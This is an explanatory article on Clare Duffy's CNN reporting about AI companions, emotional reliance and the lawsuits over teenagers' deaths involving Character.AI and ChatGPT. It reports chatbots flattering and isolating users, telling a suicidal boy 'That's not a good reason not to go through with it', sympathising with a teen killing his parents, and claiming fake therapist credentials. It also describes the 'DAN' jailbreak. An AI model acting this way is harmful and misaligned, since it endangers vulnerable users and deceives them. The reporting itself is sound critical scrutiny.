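# Clare Duffy's CNN reporting on AI companions and emotional reliance on chatbots

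## Clare Duffy's work and her early reports on attachment to chatbots

Clare Duffy is a technology reporter at CNN and the host of its podcast *Terms of Service*. Since 2024 she has reported on people who grow attached to chatbots, and on the harms that families and experts describe in some of those cases. A chatbot is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that holds a conversation in text or speech.

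Duffy, who covers Big Tech, previously wrote about footwear, apparel and banking for the Portland Business Journal. The Newswomen's Club of New York gave her a Front Page Award for her CNN reporting on the job cuts at Google in 2023, according to CNN's (2024) announcement of the podcast. Her business background shows in her first pieces on chatbots, where she asks the company about its policy and tracks the release date.

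The podcast began on 12 November 2024, three months after those first pieces. In the description of CNN's *Terms of Service with Clare Duffy* (2024), the producers complain that new technology "often inspires overblown hype — and fear", and they offer to get listeners "experimenting with these tools, without getting played by them". The show is meant for ordinary people who will use the technology anyway and want to know how it works. None of the first six episodes was about attachment. They covered parents who post pictures of their children, deepfake pornography, whether phones listen in, passwords and airport face scans. The one early episode about chatbots, on 26 November, was cheerful. In it, the psychologist Thomas Costello explained a study of whether a chatbot could argue people out of conspiracy theories, and the episode's title advised listeners to let AI help.

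### Companions, reliance, flattery and delusion

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs, or that a person uses, for friendship, romance or emotional support. This definition includes use as well as design because many of the people in Duffy's reporting use products that were not sold as companions. Researchers in a study described by Fortune (2025) similarly defined companions as "digital friends" such as Character.AI and Replika, which users can customize with particular traits. They added that people use ChatGPT and Claude in the same way, even though those products mainly answer questions.

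Character.AI and ChatGPT differ mostly in how a conversation starts. On Character.AI, a user picks or writes a character and talks to it in that role. ChatGPT opens as a general assistant, and a user who wants a boyfriend has to ask for one. Replika, which the company Luka released in 2017, goes further than either by charging for the relationship. Users could designate the chatbot as a romantic partner for $69.99 a year, according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023). Replika then had 2 million users, 250,000 of whom paid. Character.AI had 65 million visits in January 2023, up from under 10,000 several months earlier, so chatbots like these had a large audience well before Duffy wrote about them.

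Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company, which may reduce the user's contact with other people. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, even when the user is wrong. Ganesh Nair, an 18-year-old in Arkansas who had once found such agreement appealing, told Fortune, "When you're talking to AI, you are always right."

"AI psychosis" is a press term, not a diagnosis, for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. In July 2025, Duffy's colleague Pamela Brown reported a case of this kind for CNN (2025), about an Idaho man who believed that a chatbot had led him to an awakening. His wife, Kay Tanner, called it a spiritual delusion and feared she was losing him. Nobody knew at that point how common such cases were. A review of reported chatbot harms in Psychiatric Times (2025) called its own evidence "necessarily anecdotal",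 because no one had monitored the harms systematically. In her reports of summer 2024, Duffy wrote in terms of loneliness, romance and dependence, and used neither "sycophancy" nor "AI psychosis".

### What CNN had covered in 2023

No 2023 article by Duffy on attachment to chatbots has been found. Her CNN colleagues wrote about chatbots with personalities that year, beginning with the one Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February. Samantha Murphy Kelly spent some hours with it and described the exchange in *The dark side of Bing's new AI chatbot*. The chatbot first offered sympathy about the strain of juggling children and work, but later called her "rude and disrespectful". It also wrote a story about falling in love with OpenAI's chief executive and told her to call it "Sydney". Kelly complained that companies were running "real-time experiments" on the public's comfort with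 such machines, and Duffy made much the same complaint eighteen months later.

In spring 2023 Snapchat gave all its users My AI, a chatbot that ran on ChatGPT's technology and that they could rename and give a cartoon avatar. CNN reported a backlash from parents and from users who objected to "creepy" exchanges and could not remove the feature (the passage appears in George Washington University's *Parents and Users Voice Concern Over Snapchat’s New AI Bot*, 2023). Lyndsi Lee, a mother in Missouri, discouraged her 13-year-old daughter from using it and did not feel ready to teach a child to "emotionally separate humans and machines" (also quoted in Movieguide's *Why Parents Are Concerned About Snapchat’s AI Feature*). By November, Meta was promising to alert parents the first time a teenager talked to one of its AI characters (Fortune, 2023).

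Concerns about children had already appeared in print and in CNN's own coverage a year before Duffy took up the subject, but her reporting began with a different focus.

### Lisa Li and "Dan"

Duffy's earliest known report on attachment to chatbots is a television piece that aired on 8 July 2024. It featured Lisa Li, a college student and social media influencer who had been talking for months with "Dan", a version of ChatGPT. Users created Dan, short for "Do Anything Now", by getting ChatGPT past its normal way of responding, a practice usually known as jailbreaking. In the transcript (CNN, 2024), Li explains that to make the chatbot act like a boyfriend, she only had to ask it to be flirty, pay attention to her and be curious about her.

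CNN titled the online video "Woman codes ChatGPT to be her 'boyfriend'", a title that still appears in Aussiedlerbote's *OpenAI worries people may become emotionally reliant on its new ChatGPT voice*, a repost of a later Duffy article. "Codes" is misleading, since Li described no programming, only requests in plain language. How easy this was is probably the most important fact in the piece.

Duffy tells the story as an unusual romance. Li considered Dan her boyfriend "in a sense", planned dates with it and introduced it to her mother. Duffy also interviewed the chatbot, which gave predictable answers in a synthetic male voice, such as that it was "fiercely protective" of Li. The two also argued, and in one clip the chatbot tells Li that if she does not understand what they have, she can "go ahead and find someone else". Duffy presented this as evidence that the pair were like other couples,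 then moved on to Li's mother. A reporter looking for harm might have examined the exchange further, since a product was pressing on its user's fear of being left.

Duffy raised the risks of such chatbots and attributed their appeal to loneliness and social isolation. She cited Liesel Sharabi, a communication researcher at Arizona State University, who thought companies had a good deal of responsibility. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNN that the company knew ChatGPT could produce this kind of content for users with the right prompts, but that Li's case did not violate its policies. The spokesperson added that users often got a warning if their activity might break the rules. Li did not think a chatbot could act like a real human and wanted other users to know that before they got hurt.

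OpenAI's answer is a little odd because, a month later, the company wrote in a safety report that its usage policies forbid "circumventing safeguards", and Dan was meant to get around ChatGPT's usual limits. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI did not count a ban on flirting with adults as a safeguard. Duffy did not address the apparent conflict.

It is also hard to generalize from Li, whose story had gone viral before CNN reached her. In *Chinese woman goes viral for falling in love with chatbot*, Jiang reported for the South China Morning Post that Li had more than 880,000 followers on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform similar to Instagram, where she described falling in love with ChatGPT. The relationship was also material for her posts. Her case shows that a general-purpose chatbot could keep up a romantic role for months, but it is almost no help in judging how many people want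 that or how it affects them over time.

### The voice-mode article

Duffy's next piece, *OpenAI worries people may become emotionally reliant on its new ChatGPT voice* (August 2024), drew on a system card that OpenAI published on 8 August 2024. A system card is a developer's report on the safety testing of a model, and this one covered GPT-4o, the model behind a new voice mode in ChatGPT. Duffy wrote that the voice mode responds in real time, handles interruptions, laughs, says "hmm" and judges a speaker's mood from tone of voice. She noted that people had quickly compared it to *Her*, the 2013 film in which a man falls in love with a digital assistant.

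She drew three concerns from the report. OpenAI had observed users speaking to the voice mode in language "expressing shared bonds". The company thought people might form social relationships with the AI and need less human contact, which could help lonely people but might damage healthy relationships. A human-sounding voice could also lead people to trust the tool more than they should, given how often AI gets things wrong. She also reported OpenAI's remark that ChatGPT lets users interrupt at any time, and that getting used to this could change what people consider normal with each other.

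OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) contains all of this. Duffy quotes it accurately, but her omissions make the evidence look firmer than it was.

The "users" were people in early testing, which included OpenAI's internal testers and red teamers, outsiders recruited to look for faults. More than 100 red teamers worked on GPT-4o, and "anthropomorphism risks" were among the topics they covered. OpenAI gave one example of the bonding language, "This is our last day together", which could be a plain statement of fact from a tester whose access was about to end. OpenAI wrote that such language "might indicate" a connection and that the instances "appear benign", though it wanted to study how the effects might develop over longer periods and in more varied groups of people. Duffy's article includes neither qualification, and a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had seen paying customers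 become attached to the product.

Duffy's opening sentence also combines two points that OpenAI made separately. She wrote that people might come to rely on ChatGPT for companionship, "potentially leading to 'dependence,'" because of its voice. The system card uses the word "dependence" a paragraph later, where OpenAI discusses a model that completes tasks for its user and remembers details about them. This is a smaller fault than it looks, because the emotional meaning was already in the source OpenAI cited for the word, a 2023 paper on whether chatbot use leads to psychological dependence. But memory and usefulness are a different mechanism from a lifelike voice, and they apply equally to people who only type.

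Duffy did not use some related OpenAI data on trust. In a study with more than 3,800 participants, OpenAI tested whether the voice could change people's political preferences. Conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human, and a week later the effect was 0.8%. This offers little reassurance about trust, since changing someone's vote is different from getting them to believe a wrong answer about their medication. OpenAI reported no measurement of emotional reliance.

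That gap supports the article's best point, which Duffy made in her own voice. She wrote that technology companies are racing to release tools they say could upend how people live and socialize, and are doing so "before anyone really understands what those implications are", and that users then find purposes the makers never planned for. The system card supports this more fully than she said. OpenAI had begun giving the voice mode to paying users the week before it published the card. Its rule for release depended on scores in four categories: cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and the model's capacity to act autonomously. Emotional reliance had no score, so under that rule no amount of bonding among the testers would have delayed the launch. OpenAI had taken some precautions with the voice, including a filter against erotic speech, but it discussed reliance under "societal impacts",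 as a case study, and the remedy it offered was further research.

The television coverage the next morning was even less cautious. The anchor Sara Sidner promoted the segment by asking whether viewers could fall in love with an AI bot and saying that OpenAI "is warning that you might", according to the transcript from CNN (2024), although OpenAI had written nothing about love. Duffy was more careful and read the key passage aloud, including the possible benefit to lonely people. But in the continuation of the segment, from CNN (2024), she summarized the passage as being about people pulling back from human relationships, and then said that "this is already starting to happen". Her evidence was the clip of Li. Li had told Duffy that Dan spared her the "burden" of dealing with a real human, which is some evidence of that, but nothing in either report showed that Li saw less of anyone. Duffy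 ended with the point that existing technology already contributes to social isolation, but cited no research for it.

### Adults, novelty and the word "might"

Li, an adult, was the only user Duffy portrayed or quoted that summer. Duffy presented most harms as possibilities. People might withdraw, trust too much, or lose a companion when a company changed its product. Replika's users had already experienced that last harm in early 2023, and by that summer its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, was defending a limit of "PG-13 romance", Kitco reported. Duffy faulted companies in general for haste, but she did not suggest that any of them might owe something to a particular user.

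Much of the press took a similar tone. Fortune (2024) had published a Valentine's Day report on romantic chatbot apps, with adult loneliness as the background and data privacy as a leading worry. CNN also presented the subject with a good deal of amusement. When the Li piece first aired, the anchor Paula Newton promised viewers a boyfriend who "doesn't cost a cent to look after" and told them afterwards to buckle up.

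These reports don't discuss children, although parents had been complaining about My AI since the previous spring. They also don't cover deaths or court cases, and they mention OpenAI's policies only as rules that users might break. Megan Garcia did not sue Character.AI over the death of her teenage son until more than two months later.

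## Families who say chatbots harmed their children

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after using Character.AI for ten months. Garcia filed her suit that October, and Duffy interviewed her the following week. *‘There are no guardrails.’ This mom believes an AI chatbot is responsible* (October 2024) is Duffy's earliest known report on a user's death, which Garcia blames on Character.AI.

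### Megan Garcia's account

Setzer started using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after his 14th birthday. Garcia heard that he was talking to an AI chatbot and thought it was something like a video game. Within months, according to her complaint, he was "noticeably withdrawn", spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit the junior varsity basketball team. When he began having trouble at school, his parents restricted his screen time and sometimes took his phone away. They also got him a tutor and a therapist, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Garcia told Duffy that she did not know about his long conversations with the chatbots, many of them sexually explicit.

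Garcia's main accusation is that Character.AI, which advertised "AI that feels alive", knowingly designed its platform without measures that would have kept her son from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot. She alleges that this relationship drew him away from his family and that the platform did not respond adequately when he wrote about suicide. "There were no suicide pop-up boxes," she told Duffy. Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit but said it was "heartbroken" and had added such a pop-up within the past six months. Duffy pointed out that many of the company's changes came after Setzer's death.

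The chat excerpts support part of this account. In one screenshot, a bot asks Setzer whether he has been considering suicide and says it won't hate him for the answer. When he later gives a reason for hesitating, the bot replies, "That's not a good reason not to go through with it," followed by "You can't do that!" Duffy printed both lines. The ABA Journal quoted only the first, which makes the reply look like plain encouragement. Together the lines are incoherent, which is still a serious fault in a product that a 14-year-old was talking to about suicide.

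Police found the last messages on Setzer's phone. The bot asks him to "come home" and, when he suggests doing so at once, answers, "Please do, my sweet king." His family's lawyers treat this as an instruction, writing in Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* that he died immediately after a character told him to come home to her. But the bot's words do not mention death, and the program may only have been continuing a love scene. The messages are good evidence that the product was professing love to a child in crisis, though they cannot establish what he would have done without it.

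In the complaint, Garcia asks for damages and for warnings to parents and children that the product is "not suitable for minors". She also told Duffy, "I wish that children weren't allowed on Character.AI," and called the safety features that the company announced on the day she sued "too little, too late". At the time, Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13, although Apple's app store listed the app as 17+.

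Her lawyer, Matthew Bergman, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, which has also sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and Discord. He told Duffy that he views AI as "social media on steroids", but said there was "nothing social about this engagement" because Character.AI had created everything Setzer received.

That difference matters legally because Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. A company whose own program writes the messages has a weaker claim to that protection, and Garcia argues that the law does not apply to her case. Bergman overstated the point a little, since users create many of Character.AI's characters, as Duffy noted two months later, but the company's model still generates their replies.

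### The Texas families

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024 and asked a federal court to take the platform offline until the company could show that it had fixed the defects, according to Duffy's *An autistic teen’s parents say Character.AI said it was OK to kill* (December 2024).

The older of the two children, J.F., was a 17-year-old with autism whose parents did not let him use social media. He had started using Character.AI at 15 without telling them. His parents say he then almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds in a few months, and punched and bit them when they tried to cut his screen time. They allege the bots turned him against them, abused him sexually and emotionally, and encouraged him to hurt himself.

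The best-known evidence is a screenshot of a bot's reply about the limits on J.F.'s phone use. The bot brought up news stories about children who kill their parents after years of abuse and added that this "makes me understand a little bit why it happens". CNN's headline presented the reply as saying that killing his parents was "OK", while Duffy wrote more carefully in the article that the bot "implied" he could do it. The bot did express sympathy for such killings, which is alarming even without the headline. It also wrote, "I just have no hope for your parents", which is probably better evidence for the family's case because their central complaint is that the bots undermined the parents.

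The younger child, B.R., was 11 and had downloaded the app at nine. Duffy quotes none of her chats. Her parents allege that the app exposed her to "hypersexualized interactions" for almost two years before they found out. In the complaint, they presume that she registered as someone older, so the case is as much about age checks as about what the bots wrote.

CNN also ran its own tests, which are the best part of the article because they do not depend on the plaintiffs' accounts. J.F.'s parents say that a "psychologist" bot suggested to him that they had stolen his childhood. CNN found many such bots on the platform, including one that called itself a "licensed CBT therapist". Notices above and below the chat warned that the bot was not a real person and that its output was fiction, but when CNN asked for its credentials, it listed fake education and training. The tests show that a bot could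 contradict the company's disclaimer on the same screen, though they cannot show what J.F. read in 2023.

Character.AI again declined to comment on the litigation and said it was creating a separate model for teenagers. The families also sued Google, claiming that it incubated the technology. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, now work at Google. Google said that the two companies were "completely separate" and that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

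J.F.'s mother later told a Senate subcommittee that she was the second person in the United States to bring a product liability suit against an AI company for endangering a child (*Testimony of A.F*, 2025). By then her son was living in a residential treatment center.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, extending the accusation to ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users and was not sold as a companion. Adam, who was 16, began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for schoolwork and to talk about music and jiu-jitsu, according to Duffy's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide* (August 2025). Within months he was telling it about his anxiety. He died in April 2025.

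Adam's parents blame ChatGPT's habit of agreeing. They write in the complaint that it worked "exactly as designed", "to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed". They are alleging sycophancy, which Duffy called "agreeableness". They also allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods of suicide, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and took the place of people who might have helped. After Adam discussed his brother, for example, ChatGPT wrote that the brother had "only met the version of you" that Adam let him see, and that ChatGPT was "still your friend". These messages are harder to dismiss as role-play than those of a Character.AI bot.

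ChatGPT suggested a help line to Adam "again and again", but he was able to get around its safeguards, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). Duffy quoted OpenAI's general statement that ChatGPT refers people to crisis lines, but she left out that it had done so here, a fact in OpenAI's favor. The omission matters because Garcia complains that no crisis message appeared, whereas Adam received such messages and the conversations continued.

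OpenAI offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the filing. Its spokesperson also told Duffy that the safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", as parts of the model's safety training may degrade. The company was speaking generally and did not concede that this had happened in Adam's conversations. Still, the statement was unusually frank for the day of a lawsuit, and it gives the parents a specific defect to cite.

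Duffy also returned to OpenAI's August 2024 warning about social relationships with ChatGPT, which she had reported a year earlier as a worry about a new voice. Beside the Raines' complaint, the warning looks more like evidence that OpenAI foresaw the danger, particularly since Adam had used GPT-4o, the model the warning was about. The parents' lawyers say they will prove that the company rushed its chatbot to market to make billions, as Arshad reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (2025).

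The Raines want damages, age verification for every ChatGPT user, parental controls, an automatic end to any conversation that mentions suicide or self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

### Suits that other reporters covered

Hadas Gold, not Duffy, wrote *More families sue Character.AI developer, alleging app played a role* (2025), CNN's main report on the next group of suits against Character.AI, in September 2025. The families of three minors filed the suits in Colorado and New York. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide after long and sometimes sexually explicit exchanges with a chatbot. Her family included screenshots in the complaint. They say she told a bot in October 2023 that she intended to die, and that the company neither directed her to help nor told her parents.

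The family of a New York girl called "Nina" alleges that characters based on children's books made sexual remarks to her, and that one told her that her mother was "not a good mother". Nina's mother cut off her access to the app after reading about Setzer, and Nina attempted suicide shortly afterwards. The timing is consistent with dependence on the app, but also with distress that had other causes and that losing the app made worse.

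Character.AI cited its self-harm resources and its separate version for under-18s. Two of the families also accused Google of misleading them through Family Link, its parental-control service. In *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025* (2025), Bergman's firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, called Character.AI's age rating in Google's store fraudulent. Google replied that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets those ratings.

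On 6 November 2025, Bergman's firm and the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. No report by Duffy on these filings has been found. Four of the suits concern deaths, and the others come from people who say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the dead as 17, 23, 26 and 48. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT caused these harms even in people with no earlier mental health problems, which would make it harder for OpenAI to blame a user's existing illness.

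According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI faces 4 wrongful death lawsuits*, OpenAI told CNN the situation was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it had updated ChatGPT in early October to better recognize distress. The conversations in the suits took place before that update, so it doesn't address the families' allegations.

All these complaints are limited as evidence because the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the excerpts, and a few damning lines from months of conversation may not be typical. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, cautioned that the lawyers' motion to join the OpenAI cases was "a partisan presentation". The same caution applies to the complaints that Duffy and Gold quoted.

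### A defective product or protected speech

The families rely mainly on product liability, the branch of law that people use to sue over unsafe cars and appliances. They have to show that a product's design or warnings were defective and that the defect caused the injury. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* explains that under strict liability, a court can then hold the maker responsible without proof of negligence or ill intent. Garcia also claimed negligence, in case a court required proof that the company had been careless.

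Lawyers had already used this approach against social media companies, suing over the design of a feed instead of any particular post. It worked well enough that in November 2025 a Los Angeles judge ordered Meta, Snap and the owners of TikTok and YouTube to face trial over claims that they designed their platforms to addict young people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims* (2025).

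A chatbot's design is harder to separate from its words. Bergman's argument that Character.AI created the messages helps him against Section 230, but it also gives the company a reason to claim First Amendment protection, which it has done. Character.AI compared the case to a 1980s lawsuit against Ozzy Osbourne by parents who blamed one of his songs for their son's suicide, the ABA Journal reported. It also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

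On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in the Middle District of Florida, let most of Garcia's case proceed. Tech Justice Law, which represents the plaintiffs, says she concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. The ABA Journal reports only that she was not prepared to rule that "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot) were protected speech. That much narrower ruling would have let Character.AI raise the free-speech defence again later. The ABA Journal's account is safer to rely on, because the plaintiffs' lawyers have an interest in a sweeping precedent.

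Conway also allowed the claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI to proceed, although Google insisted that the companies were unrelated. She did not decide whether the product was defective or caused Setzer's death, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers only whether the law would then offer a remedy.

Some lawyers doubt that the families' theory should win. John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted by JURIST, argues that strict liability would discourage companies from releasing AI systems that do more good than harm, because courts see the injuries and not the benefits. His objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the negligence claims. James Gatto, a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, told the ABA Journal that each case would depend on its facts, including whether there were safeguards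 and whether the user was at fault.

Developers also argue that a clear warning should protect them. A radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation over its chatbot's false statements lost, partly because the company had warned users that the chatbot's output could be wrong. CNN's test of the "licensed" therapist bot suggests that this defence is weaker, at least for children, when the chatbot contradicts the warning.

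### The settlement and the cases against OpenAI

Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google before her case reached a jury. In *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (January 2026), Duffy reported that a court filing of 7 January showed the agreement, and that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available when Duffy wrote. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST.

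Nearly a week later, Character.AI and Bergman's firm issued a joint statement that praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety. In the Texas complaint, Bergman's side had called the same product "defective and deadly". Duffy quoted the statement without remarking on the change. The change had some basis, since Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chats the previous autumn, which was close to what Garcia had wished for in her first interview. But the settlement ended the best chance of an early decision on whether a chatbot's words are protected speech, and on whether this chatbot had contributed to a child's death.

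Those questions now arise in the OpenAI cases. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among them. By 1 December there were 33, The San Francisco Focal reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one court manage the suits together, but each family still has to prove its own claim. In November the families still did not know whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

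One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His father, Charbel Habib, alleges that the chatbot began these discussions unprompted and convinced Mathias that life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says Mathias had no history of mental illness and police found no family or emotional cause for his death. This rules out some other explanations but does not prove that ChatGPT caused his death. His father believes AI will help cure cancer, but he questions the purpose of letting it talk to children.

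State governments have also sued OpenAI, on different grounds from the families. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to build dependency. Bernard and Hendrix trace much of the eight states' case to the states' earlier claims against Meta, which settled in August. A deception claim depends largely on what OpenAI promised and what it knew, so the states may have an easier task than families suing over a death, who must also prove that the chatbot helped to cause it.

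## Companies and users who defend AI companions

The families who sued see a child's bond with a chatbot as the result of dangerous design. Avi Schiffmann, the 23-year-old head of a company called Friend, deliberately designs for such bonds and thinks more people should have them. Duffy's interview with him, CNN's *Trying out Friend, the Viral AI Necklace* (2025), contains the fullest defence of AI companions in her work.

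### The Friend necklace

Friend is a round white pendant that listens all the time and stores "memories" of what it hears. If the wearer holds it and speaks, it answers by text message in a phone app. It costs $129. The company had sold about 5,000 by early November 2025, when Duffy recorded the interview. Schiffmann said hundreds of thousands of people used a chatbot version on its website.

Schiffmann complained to Duffy that everyone in San Francisco was trying to make people 5% more productive, when relationships were the deepest part of life. He thinks many young people befriend whoever sits next to them in science class and never find anyone who believes in their ideas. His roommates believed in him, and he wants to "bottle" that kind of friendship. He acknowledges that the pendant isn't human and compares it to a dog, as another kind of companion. He says many of his customers have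 spouses and children.

His best example is a woman in her fifties or sixties with a rare blood cancer. She emailed him that she couldn't talk to anyone in her life about it, and that months of talking to her Friend had helped her a lot. This is probably the strongest case for companions in Duffy's reporting, because the pendant only has to be better than having no one to talk to. But it is one email, chosen by the man who sells the pendant, so it needs the same caution as the chat excerpts that lawyers choose for a complaint.

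Duffy tested Schiffmann's view mainly by putting critics' objections to him. Friend had spent $1 million on posters in the New York subway, and people tore them down or covered them with hostile graffiti. Duffy asked him whether these critics were wrong to think people should invest more in each other. Schiffmann replied, without citing a study or being asked for one, that an AI friend could improve human relationships by giving people an outlet.

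He argued that a stubborn companion holds people's attention better than an agreeable one, so his company has a business reason to make Friend push back. If he is right, competition might reduce sycophancy without regulation. However, he was defending disagreement because it keeps people talking, and Garcia's complaint about Character.AI is that its makers wanted to keep children talking.

Schiffmann added that a real relationship needs "the possibility to even lead you astray entirely". Duffy then raised the cases in which chatbots had encouraged people toward self-harm, and asked how he was planning for such dangers. He expected "plenty of issues", thought the benefits far outweighed them, and named no safeguard. Duffy had reported on the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine by then, but she let this go and asked whether he had based the chatbot's personality on his own. ("Yeah, kind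 of," he said.)

Schiffmann was better prepared on privacy. Each pendant keeps its own memories, and an owner who smashes it with a hammer loses them for good. He first told Duffy that the data was not in a cloud, then corrected himself and said that it was "in a sense", but encrypted so that nobody can read it without the device. He wants the data stored this way partly because he does not want a court to subpoena him over a customer's crime. (In June 2026 Duffy's podcast devoted an episode to chatbot conversations as evidence in court, according to CNN.) The encryption does not protect people near the wearer, who have not agreed to be recorded. Duffy noted that Friend's privacy policy makes the wearer responsible for obeying recording laws, and she advised wearers to tell the people around them.

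The same design makes the companion easy to lose. One customer had told Schiffmann that he would wear his Friend for the rest of his life, and Duffy asked what would happen if someone like that broke it. Schiffmann compared this to a best friend being hit by a car and said that the relationship is real because it can end. The comparison is weak because making the device impossible to back up was a design choice.

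Duffy also tried a pendant, which she named Clifford, but mostly struggled to think of anything to tell it. Friend cannot draw on the internet as ChatGPT can, so when she asked about an upcoming trip, it could do little more than wish her a good time. But days after the interview it asked how her reporting was going, and she could see how people might come to feel that it knew them. A busy reporter's short trial is a fair test of the gadget, but hardly of Schiffmann's claim about people who have no one to confide in. Duffy ended by telling listeners not to let AI relationships take away from human ones.

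### Chatbots of the dead and the dying

Two earlier episodes deal with chatbots modelled on a particular person. In April 2025 the audio producer Rebecca Nolan described the chatbot she had made of her dead father. Duffy then asked Mary-Frances O'Connor, a psychology professor at the University of Arizona, whether AI has therapeutic benefits for grieving people. CNN's description of the episode doesn't include her answer. In an article in Dazed, O'Connor called continuing bonds with the dead "a very powerful motivator for people". That explains why someone would want a grief bot, but not whether using one helps. The same article includes the objection that such bots make money from attachment "to something that was never truly there".

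Lucy Simic, who learned in 2018 that she had stage 4 cancer, worked with David Usher, the head of ReimagineAI, to make LucyAI, a chatbot they trained on her thoughts and memories. In August 2025 Duffy talked to Usher, Simic and the chatbot at a New York gallery. CNN's description of the episode presents LucyAI as an early example of a new kind of memoir or scrapbook. This claim is more modest than Schiffmann's and easier to accept, partly because Simic, unlike Nolan's father, could object if the chatbot got her wrong.

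All these users are adults. Two were dealing with cancer and one with a death. Their reasons for wanting a companion don't easily apply to a 14-year-old on Character.AI, and companies with young users have relied on a different defence.

### Character.AI's first safeguards

Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, told Wired that the app is role-play and entertainment and "very rarely" a true replacement for any human, Futurism reported. By contrast, Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had said her product was meant for "long-term commitment", which could even mean marriage, according to Duffy's *Senators demand information from AI companion apps following kids’ safety concerns, lawsuits* (April 2025). Anand's description suits a company facing lawsuits better, but it works only if users believe it, and CNN had found Character.AI bots that contradicted it.

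The company also claimed that it could manage the risks. Duffy's *There are no guardrails* lists four changes it announced in October 2024, on the day Garcia sued. It would improve its detection of conversations that broke its rules, update the disclaimer that the bot is not a person, show users a notice after an hour on the platform, and make the model less likely to show sensitive or suggestive content to under-18s. Garcia replied that this was "too little, too late". She was objecting partly to the timing, as her son had died eight months earlier, and also to the whole approach, because all four changes assumed that children would keep using the product.

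In December, days after the two Texas families sued, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls. The main aim was to stop its chatbots from engaging in romance with teenagers, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. But parents still had no clear way to know that a teenager was using the app unless the teenager told them, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

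The promised tool, Parental Insights, arrived in March 2025. It sends a parent a weekly email that includes how much time a teenager spent on the site and which characters the teenager talked to most. The teenager has to switch it on and can later switch it off, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). This is a serious weakness because a teenager like J.F., the older child in the Texas case, who had hidden his use from his parents, would be unlikely to switch it on.

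### Officials ask for explanations

A week after that announcement, Democratic Senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch wrote to the chatbot companies Character.AI, Chai and Luka, the maker of Replika, and gave the letter to CNN first. They complained that users place "unearned trust" in these chatbots and confide in them about subjects, including suicide, that the bots are "wholly unqualified to discuss". They asked each company for its past and present safety measures, the names of the people in charge of safety, and an account of the data behind its models. They also asked for any research on whether the measures worked. This was probably the most useful request, because the companies' announcements described features but gave no results. Character.AI told CNN that it took the concerns "very seriously", while Luka and Chai did not reply, according to Futurism.

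Duffy's *FTC investigating AI ‘companion’ chatbots amid growing concern about harm to kids* (September 2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI that month to explain how they measure their chatbots' effects on young users and how they warn parents. The agency also asked how the companies make money from engagement. That question matters because a company that earns more from longer conversations loses revenue when a reminder to take a break works.

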